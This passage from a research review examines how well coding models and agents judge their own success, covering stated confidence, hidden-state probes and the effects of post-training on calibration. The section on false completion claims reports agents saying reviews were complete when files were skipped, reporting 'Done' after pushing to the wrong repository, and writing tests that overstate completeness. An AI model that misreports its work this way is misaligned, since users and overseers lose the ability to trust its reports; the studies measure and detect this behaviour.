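In the extreme case, average overconfidence shrinks to 8 percentage points for GPT, 25 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. The success rates have standard errors of about 5 points, so the remaining gaps for GPT and Claude could be due to chance. The sample may also contain more than 30 broken tasks, since OpenAI's engineers put the share at 34% and a random draw of 100 tasks could easily include four or five more than the average. Closing Claude's gap would take 34 hidden successes and closing GPT's would take 38, but closing Gemini's would take 55.

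However, the extreme case is very unlikely, because models that solve a third of the tasks or fewer would have to have solved every broken task. Some of the broken tasks also have weak tests, which bias the figures the other way. Under the milder assumption, the gaps are 23, 46 and 22 points. So the overconfidence is very probably real, but its size is much less certain than it appears from the recorded figures.

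Label errors matter even more for the bug-finding prompt, which produced average predictions of 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. In the extreme case, this prompt would leave GPT underconfident by 4 points and Claude by 10. GPT's average would still be closer to its actual success rate with the bug-finding prompt, but Claude's would be closer with the ordinary prompt. Such errors also lower measured discrimination. If they were unrelated to confidence, GPT's AUROC of 0.58 for predictions made after the work would correspond to a true value of about 0.65, which is still modest.

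### When the working agent predicts its own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their own success, starting with tasks that require a single function. Before writing any code, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their percentage chance of solving each of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in a finished answer.

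Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a failure would be a very costly mistake. Most models ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. To maximise its expected profit, a model should accept a contract whenever its chance of success is above 50%. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The researchers told the model the outcome of each contract it accepted before offering the next one.

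GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts. Its AUROC did not improve, but its profits rose because its ranking was already useful and it applied a stricter cutoff. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given the probabilities they stated, so the losses came mainly from those probabilities being too high. The contracts were easier to tell apart than ordinary work would be, because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed.

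The third experiment is the most similar to Kaddour's. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting. It was told that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

Barkan and colleagues found that most models' predictions did not improve as the agents learned about each task, contrary to what they had expected. The AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call for only four of the ten models. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved the ranking of solved tasks above failed ones. Their confidence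 then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps the ranking was worse than at the start. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

Confidence rose for the Sonnet models in Barkan's study but fell for all three models in Kaddour's. One likely reason is that Barkan's agents were predicting the result of their own ongoing work, while Kaddour's assessors were looking at another agent's unfinished run. The models and benchmarks also differed. In both studies, changes in confidence during a run poorly predicted its outcome.

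In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve AI research methods, one agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Agents tended to make such optimistic predictions after changing code or launching a job, before they had any results from it.

### Newer models on an easier benchmark

More recent models have produced much better rankings, although in a simpler setting. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote patches for about 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, reflected on their work and stated how confident they were.

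| Model | Patches that passed | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.79 | 0.11 |

With 500 tasks, the gap between these AUROCs and the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for estimates made after the work is too large to be due to chance. Better models may be part of the reason, but each model also wrote its patch in a single call, so it had no long run to assess. SWE-bench Verified is also older, and a model that remembers the original fix may be more confident and more often right.

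Zhang and colleagues also tested longer runs outside software repair. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 on ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated science experiments, but only 0.58 to 0.83 on AppWorld, where they operate simulated apps. Zhang and colleagues point out that a failed AppWorld run can look successful, because every request to an app may return a success code even though the agent has booked the wrong day. When each model reread its whole AppWorld run as a judge, the ranking of runs improved for two models and worsened for the other two.

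An agent can also recognize that a task will fail without acting on that knowledge. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered command-line tasks so that nobody could complete them, for instance by requesting eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also gave up for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. Changing the software around the model, with no retraining, raised the score from 45% to 94% on the tasks used to choose the changes. But in a customer-service setting, when the same approach rewarded only giving up, success on new, solvable tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9 of 32.

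### False claims that the work is finished

Most developers never ask an agent for a probability. They read its final message, which may just say that the work is done. A false claim that the work is done differs from a bad prediction because the agent's own record of its work can show that the claim is false before anyone runs a test.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a set and then report what they had covered. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. Agents still missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review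 missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Real projects show a similar problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from developers' sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository.

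A program can pass its tests even when the agent's claim that it works is false. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that test suites written by agents could make a program look more complete than it was. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents from a written request and two sample cases. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. An agent that bases its confidence on the checks it can see will be overconfident when those checks cover only a small part of the request.

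Comparing an agent's report with the record of its work catches many false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the agent's record up to that point and a list of common kinds of false claim. The model found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were false. Some of this advantage may arise because the same researchers wrote the list and labelled the reports.

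## Do hidden states reveal correctness that the output does not?

A language model's hidden states could contain information about whether a program works even when the model's token probabilities and stated confidence don't. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the hidden states typically consist of 4,096 numbers for each token at each of 32 layers. Researchers test for such information by looking for a pattern in these numbers that separates passing programs from failing ones.

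### Reading the signal

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect programs with known test results, and put each one in a prompt with its task.
2. Run the model over the prompt without generating any text, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token.
3. Using some of the tasks, fit a rule that separates the hidden states of passing programs from those of failing ones.
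4. Choose the best layer on a separate set of tasks, then measure the rule's accuracy on tasks that played no part in fitting it or choosing the layer.

The rule can be a probe, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. A simpler rule uses the difference between two averages:

direction = mean hidden state of passing programs − mean hidden state of failing programs

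To score a new program, researchers multiply each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and we had one passing and one failing program for each of two tasks:

| Task | Passing program | Failing program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

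The mean difference is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new program at (3, 5) scores 6, and one at (2, 5) scores 4.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the method described earlier for finding the main direction among the differences, can give a different answer. It first subtracts the average difference from each difference, which here leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes what the two pairs had in common, so the main direction is now the second number. This happens when every difference is taken as passing minus failing. With thousands of numbers and noisier data, the loss is rarely so complete, but PCA still finds the direction in which the differences vary most, which may not be correctness.

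### Picking the correct program out of four

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues applied the PCA method to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each test task came with four programs, one of them correct, so guessing would pick the correct program about 25% of the time. They used 151 HumanEval tasks and 457 BigCodeBench tasks. They fitted the direction on a tenth of the tasks, chose the layer on another tenth and tested on the rest.

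These are the percentages of tasks on which each score put the correct program first:

| Benchmark and model | Token probability | Stated confidence | True or False | Hidden-state direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
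| HumanEval, Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |

The hidden-state direction did best in every row. One HumanEval task, mentioned earlier, is to sum the odd numbers in even positions. A wrong program started at position 1, so it added numbers from the odd positions. CodeLlama gave this program a higher probability than the correct one, but the direction ranked the correct one higher.

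However, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three wrong ones always came from other language models. A direction that detected reference solutions by their style would do well on this test without detecting correctness.

The token probabilities suggest that the models do distinguish between the two kinds of program. On BigCodeBench, the correct program was the most probable of the four only about 5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models therefore systematically assigned lower probability to the reference solutions than to the failed attempts. Discarding the most probable program and guessing among the other three would have succeeded about 31% of the time. The direction was derived from labelled examples, so it could reflect this pattern, whereas the token probabilities were used without labels.

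#### Choosing among a model's own programs

A second experiment removes the difference in authorship. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each model write ten programs per task, then used each score to choose one. Since all ten programs are for the same task, the difficulty of the task can't help either. Averaged over the four models, the chosen program passed this often:

| Way of choosing | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
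|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 57.5% | 4.4% |
| Stated confidence | 36.8% | 4.0% |
| Direction fitted on the same benchmark | 56.4% | 3.5% |
| Direction fitted on MBPP+ | 41.1% | 5.2% |
| Direction fitted on model-written tasks | 59.5% | 5.5% |

Most of the advantage disappeared. The direction fitted on BigCodeBench, which had found the reference solution more than half the time, did slightly worse than random choice for all four models. On HumanEval, the direction fitted on that benchmark did about as well as token probability. The best results came from a direction fitted on a handful of tasks and solutions written by a Llama model, where the same model wrote both the correct and incorrect programs.

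These differences are mostly small, and Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues note that only a few of their comparisons are statistically significant. One large difference shows that a direction can fail on new data. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, using the direction fitted on MBPP+ to choose a program gave a working one 28% of the time, compared with 65% for a random choice, so the direction tended to rank failing programs above working ones.

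The paper's headline gains are larger because they include cases where a developer can try several of the top-ranked programs. On BigCodeBench, ranking programs by the best direction improved on a single attempt by 51.1% on average, but ranking them randomly improved on it by 32.5%, so much of the gain came from having more attempts.

### How much the result depends on the settings

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) followed up in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* by trying 576 combinations of model, data, prompt, token position and method on the same four-way test. The mean difference generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but no other setting was consistently better.

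The best token position depended on the benchmark, so tuning the method on one benchmark would have selected the worse position for the other. With the mean-difference method and a prompt containing only the task and the code, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75%, compared with 50% to 64% for the average.

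The source of the training examples mattered even more on BigCodeBench. These are the average accuracies over all the other settings:

| Direction fitted on | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Model-written tasks | 22% | 42% |

The lower rows are closer to real use, because a developer's next task won't come from the benchmark used to fit the direction. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on model-written tasks was no better than guessing.

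#### Programs that differ by one bug

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also tried to isolate the bug. They made one small change to each of a set of reference solutions, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept only the changed programs that failed the tests. Each changed program had nearly the same length, style and author as its original, which makes this the most direct control for those properties in any of the studies.

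A direction fitted on such pairs from BigCodeBench separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. But on the original test, which had one reference solution and three failed attempts by models, it scored 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A mean-difference direction fitted on ordinary pairs from BigCodeBench averaged 56.7%. On HumanEval, the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

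Part of the BigCodeBench failure came from choosing the wrong layer. When the researchers chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own tasks, accuracy rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Having a model rewrite the faulty programs, for example with new variable names, made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. The direction may also reflect how natural the code looks to the model. A random edit makes a program look odd, so the unedited one would score higher. On BigCodeBench, the reference solutions look less natural to the models than the failed attempts do, so the same direction would tend to score a wrong program higher. That difference is weaker on HumanEval, which would explain the smaller drop there. Nobody has tested this, but comparing the direction's scores with token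 probabilities would be an easy first test.

### Learning where to look

If the best layer and token vary between models, a method could learn from data which ones to use. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProbe, a system that does this. It collects hidden states from several layers at four tokens, the first and last of the whole reply and the first and last of the code. It learns a weight for each hidden state, combines the weighted states and passes the result to a small neural network that predicts whether the code is correct.

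One example is the MBPP task described earlier, in which a function should check for a difference of two squares. CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder all wrote programs that checked for a sum. An older probe that always reads the last token at the last layer caught the error in only one of the three programs, while AutoProbe caught it in all three. Comparing the programs' outputs would have missed the error, because all three had it.

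The overall results are less impressive when compared with the base rates. Vu and colleagues tested six models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on short standalone functions and on DevEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects. For the standalone functions, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another. The "constant answer" columns below give the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. These figures assume that HumanEval was the standalone test set and that the DevEval test programs had the same mix of labels as the full set.

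| Model | Standalone: AutoProbe | Standalone: constant answer | Projects: AutoProbe | Projects: constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 63% | 53% | 87% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68% | 61% | 81% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 68% | 59% | 81% | 84% |
| Magicoder 7B | 69% | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 65% | 56% | 84% | 87% |

On project code, where most programs fail, AutoProbe's accuracy is within about five points of what always answering "incorrect" would achieve. Vu and colleagues suggest that AutoProbe does better there because longer code has richer patterns, but the higher share of failures is a simpler explanation. The probe does capture some information about correctness, since its F1 score, which penalises a classifier for ignoring one of the two labels, beats that of the constant answer for five of the six models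 on project code. For CodeLlama 7B, the probe scores 0.78 and the constant answer scores 0.71.

For standalone functions, judging correctness from the code worked much better than judging it from the hidden states. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the same programs correctly 91% to 97% of the time. It is a much stronger model than the six that wrote the code and can probably solve most of these tasks itself. On project code, where it couldn't see the surrounding files, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 87%.

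AutoProbe also had to be trained separately for each model. When Vu and colleagues trained it on two models and tested it on a third, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52 when the third was CodeLlama, and by less for the other two. This is unsurprising, since a given position in the hidden state need not represent the same thing in different models.

AutoProbe appeared to transfer better between programming languages, with an average F1 of 0.80 on a language left out of training. But the test used translations of the same HumanEval tasks, and the training data apparently included each task in other languages. AutoProbe could have learned which tasks DeepSeek Coder usually fails and used that to predict correctness in the new language.

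### A prediction from the prompt alone

A probe can use only task difficulty if the model hasn't written any code yet. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested such a probe on Qwen3-4B and 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model wrote one program per task, and 40% of the programs passed.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its effect, the study predicted each number in the hidden state from prompt length and kept only the remainder, which lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842. The study reports a margin of 0.008 from 50 random splits of the tasks, but those splits all reuse the same 444 tasks, so the margin understates the uncertainty about new tasks, which has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

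Length is only one sign of difficulty. LiveCodeBench also labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, but the study doesn't report how well those labels alone would predict success, or how well the probe predicts success among tasks with the same label. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were cut off. A probe that recognised tasks with long solutions would predict those failures even if it couldn't predict mistakes in the code.

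The probe's AUROC is close to the 0.88 that Kadavath and colleagues reported for a model trained to predict its own success from the task. Both results suggest that a model's internal state reflects which tasks it can solve. Like other measures of task difficulty, these predictions can help users decide which tasks to give a model, but not which of its programs for a given task to use.

### Coding agents

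The correctness of a coding agent's program can change as the agent edits it. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They ran the tests after each edit and labeled every token the agent wrote until its next edit with the result. They then trained logistic-regression probes to predict a token's label from the model's hidden state at that token.

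| Model | AUROC, Verified | AUROC, Pro | Trained on Pro, tested on Verified | Trained on Verified, tested on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Silva and colleagues kept all runs on the same task together when splitting the data, so the probes couldn't memorise tasks. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, so the original result doesn't come from having many numbers to fit. The signal also carried over to the other benchmark with a modest loss.

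None of these controls accounts for how far the run has progressed. Before the first edit, the code always fails, because each task starts with tests that the original project doesn't pass. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything. Suppose half of all tokens come before the first edit, and the code is correct for 40% of the rest. A probe that detected only whether an edit had been made would have an AUROC of about 0.81.

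The true proportions may be less favourable to such a score, but there is some evidence that probes can use shallow information. Even at the first layer, where the model has done very little computation, the AUROC for full correctness was between 0.59 and 0.66. Agents also see the output of any tests they run, so a probe might be detecting a message such as "all tests passed" in the agent's context. Comparing only tokens at the same stage of a run, with the same visible test results, would show how well the probe predicts correctness without these cues.

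For the same reason, these AUROCs don't show that hidden states beat the poor predictions agents make when asked. Kaddour and colleagues compared runs at the same stage and asked whether each would eventually succeed, while Silva and colleagues pooled all stages and asked whether the code was correct at that moment.

#### Predicting later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would be correct some number of steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, as that number rose to 25, AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. They call this predictive range a "latent programming horizon" and take it as a sign that agents represent code they haven't yet written.

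A probe could also predict the future without any such plan. The median run has only two edits, so the code 25 steps later is often the same code. If the hidden state reflects the task's difficulty, a probe could also partly predict success at any distance. This would explain why AUROC levels off at about 0.60 on Pro, even 50 steps ahead, instead of falling to 0.50. To separate planning from difficulty, researchers could test whether the probe predicts which of several runs on the same task will succeed.

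### Effective rank

Rathnasuriya and Yang examined a broader property of hidden states called effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of them spreads over. It is usually calculated as e raised to the entropy of the shares of the spread in each direction. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while one share of 97% and three of 1% give about 1.2.

Rathnasuriya and Yang call this part of their work exploratory, so it justifies further tests but doesn't establish a usable confidence score. Program length would be an important control here too. If researchers calculate effective rank over a program's tokens, it can't exceed the number of tokens, so longer programs can reach higher values.

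### From a ranking to a probability

None of these results shows that the probes' confidence is calibrated. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues use scores along a direction only to compare programs. Logistic regression and AutoProbe's classifier produce probabilities, but the studies evaluate them by AUROC, accuracy or F1 and don't report expected calibration error (ECE).

Silva and colleagues describe their probes as calibrated and mention a low Brier score for predicting whether code parses, but they note that a nearly constant prediction would also score well. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 92% of the labels are positive, so always predicting 0.92 would give a Brier score of about 0.07. The probe's AUROC was below 0.60, so the low Brier score mostly reflects how rarely the code fails to parse.

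A probe's probabilities are also likely to become miscalibrated when the share of correct programs changes. In Vu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B passes 63% of the time on MBPP and 25% on project code. If a probe trained on MBPP kept predicting 63% on average, it would be overconfident by 38 percentage points on project code, even if it still ranked the programs well.

### Does the model use the information?

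A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can extract information about whether the code is correct from the model's hidden states. Silva and colleagues caution that decodable information isn't necessarily causal, and the model may never use it when choosing tokens. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that the model "knows" its code is wrong.

Whether the model uses the information that a probe reads may not matter to a developer who wants a warning about bad code, since a probe that ranked new programs reliably would be useful either way. It matters a great deal for the idea that models write faulty code despite having detected the fault. If that idea is right, better code could come from getting the model to use what it has already computed.

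Researchers could test this by pushing the hidden states along the correctness direction while the model writes, then running the resulting programs. If the direction represents correctness and the model uses it, more programs should pass their tests. If it only represents the style of reference solutions, the programs should look more like reference solutions but fail just as often. Silva and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

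## What do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to calibration?

Most of the models discussed so far were trained in several stages. Each stage rewards something different, so it can change a model's confidence without changing how often its code works.

### What each stage rewards

| Stage | Training material | What earns a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large sample of text and code | A high probability for each token that actually came next |
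| Instruction tuning | Requests paired with good answers | A high probability for each token of the given answer |
| Learning from human preferences | Answers that people have compared | Answers that people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Tasks with an automatic check, such as a test suite | Answers that pass the check |

In pretraining, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose again that half of all programmers solve a task with a loop and half with a built-in function. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives the loop 0.9 and the built-in function 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, for an average of 1.20. Pretraining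 therefore penalises overconfidence about the next token, but it doesn't test whether programs work.

Instruction tuning usually uses the same loss as pretraining, averaged over the tokens of the answer. *Code Comparison Tuning for Code Large Language Models* (2024) describes this loss for code models. The training text is different, however. If every answer in the tuning set uses a loop, the model minimizes its loss by predicting a loop with a probability close to 1. Its probabilities then match a small, uniform collection of answers instead of the way programmers in general write.

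Learning from human preferences no longer compares the model's output with a body of text. One common method trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning, often with the PPO algorithm, to train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. RLVR rewards the model only for passing the check. In the loop example, both solutions pass, so the model earns the same reward whether it alternates between them or always writes the loop.

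### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%, both apparently in percentage points. The chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, added another 2.7% to ECE. These results are for language models in general, and the effect on code could differ.

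Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+. After instruction tuning, both models were more confident in programs that failed. OpenCoder's mean token probability on failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and the entropy of its predictions on them fell by about half, from 0.475 to 0.240. Both measures shifted by similar amounts on its passing programs.

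The effect on discrimination was different for the two models:

| Model and score | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder, mean token probability | 0.523 | 0.509 | −0.014 (−0.091 to 0.065) |
| OpenCoder, entropy | 0.492 | 0.524 | +0.032 (−0.047 to 0.114) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, mean token probability | 0.439 | 0.565 | +0.126 (0.045 to 0.209) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, entropy | 0.442 | 0.567 | +0.126 (0.044 to 0.208) |

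OpenCoder's AUROC was close to chance before and after tuning, and the intervals are wide enough to hide a modest change either way. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC clearly improved. Its base version tended to be more confident in programs that failed, while its tuned version was slightly more confident in programs that passed. One possible reason is that base models sometimes repeat themselves or keep writing after the answer is finished. Repeated text has a high probability, so these failures would receive high confidence, and tuning could raise AUROC just by removing the extra text. Checking the failed programs for repetition would test this.

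Higher confidence in failing programs doesn't mean that calibration got worse overall. The tuned OpenCoder had a mean confidence of about 0.92 and passed 71% of the tasks, a gap of about 21 points. The base model's mean confidence was about 0.87, so its gap was smaller only if it passed more than about 66% of the tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't give the base models' pass rates for this comparison, so we can't tell whether tuning widened or narrowed the gap.

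### Learning from preferences

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, which included learning from human preferences. Confidence matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

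That result doesn't carry over easily to code. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of the next token is also the probability of the answer, so pretraining can calibrate it directly. The probability of a whole program doesn't measure how likely the program is to work, even after pretraining, so instruction tuning and reinforcement learning have less calibration to destroy.

Preference training can affect stated confidence too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested a PPO-trained model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, it put most of the probability on 10.

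*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) is a more controlled comparison, again without code, of three ways to train Qwen3-4B on the same question answering, text classification and school mathematics data. Ordinary supervised training, which uses the same loss function as instruction tuning, gave well-calibrated confidence. DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made calibration worse. However, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was a random wrong label or, for the mathematics and trivia questions, an empty reply, rather than an answer that people had judged worse. Learning to prefer an answer to an empty reply teaches a model nothing about which of its answers are doubtful, so DPO with human comparisons might harm calibration less.

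### How GRPO treats a confident mistake

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer gets a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. If a model writes four programs for a task and only the first passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

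| Program | Mean token probability | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Pass | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.60 | Fail | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.90 | Fail | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.99 | Fail | 0 | −0.58 |

Programs B and D get the same advantage, although the model was far more confident in D. If we treated these probabilities as forecasts, the Brier score would penalise D by 0.98 and B by 0.36.

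If all four programs fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The correctness reward for that task then has no effect on training, however confident the model was. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

Confident mistakes are also the most likely to make every program in a group fail. Suppose a program's success depends on a single choice, and the model picks the wrong option with probability p. All four programs in a group fail with probability p⁴, which is 13% when p is 0.6 and 96% when p is 0.99. With groups of eight, the figures are 2% and 92%. GRPO therefore has far fewer chances to correct the confident mistake than the hesitant one. Tasks with mixed results still change the model, and if they make it more decisive in general, it may also become more decisive on tasks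 it always fails.

#### Does the reward force confidence upwards?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that overconfidence is built into this kind of training because, unless something explicitly keeps entropy up, the best strategy is always to put all the probability on one correct answer. But the paper's appendix shows that any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the reward allows this concentration but doesn't require it. For example, a model that alternates between a working loop and a working built-in function does as well as one that always writes the loop.

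Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many algorithms of this family reduce entropy as they train, concentrating probability on fewer answers, and that even numerical precision affects how much. This does no harm on a task where the model has learned a correct answer, because a confidence near 1 is accurate if the answer always passes. But the model is overconfident if it is just as decisive on a new task and gets it wrong.

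Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a model's predictions too extreme. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of random outcomes whose true probabilities the experimenters knew. GRPO pushed predictions to the highest available value when the true probability was above 0.5 and to the lowest when it was below. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for GRPO without the division and for two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO.

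An example shows how the division can do this. If an outcome occurs 80% of the time and the reward is based on the Brier score, predicting 0.95 instead of 0.85 gains 0.02 when the outcome occurs and loses 0.18 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the higher prediction does better on average because it gains 80% of the time. The finding can't explain overconfidence from ordinary training on test results, where the reward doesn't depend on a predicted probability.

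### The rise from 0.88 to 0.98

Ma and colleagues also measured confidence while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The training problems, from the DeepScaleR collection, and the test, a 2024 competition for school students called AIME, both covered mathematics rather than code.

The paper defines this kind of confidence as the product of the token probabilities. A product of 0.88 over a 1,000-token solution would need a typical token probability of about 0.9999, so the figures are more likely per-token averages, which would measure how predictable the text had become.

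The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy shrank slightly, from about 61 points to 56. The model remained very confident in its wrong answers. If its confidence averaged 0.98 overall and 57.5% of its answers were wrong, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.965.

Ma and colleagues base their claim of worse calibration on positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They report that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, but their results table gives these numbers as averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The same table shows ECE falling from 0.311 to 0.248. PCE can't exceed ECE under the printed formula, so the paper must have calculated it some other way. The ECE of 0.370 for AIME 2024 after training also conflicts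 with the confidence curve, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 56 points. The rise in confidence may well be real, but these figures don't show how much calibration worsened.

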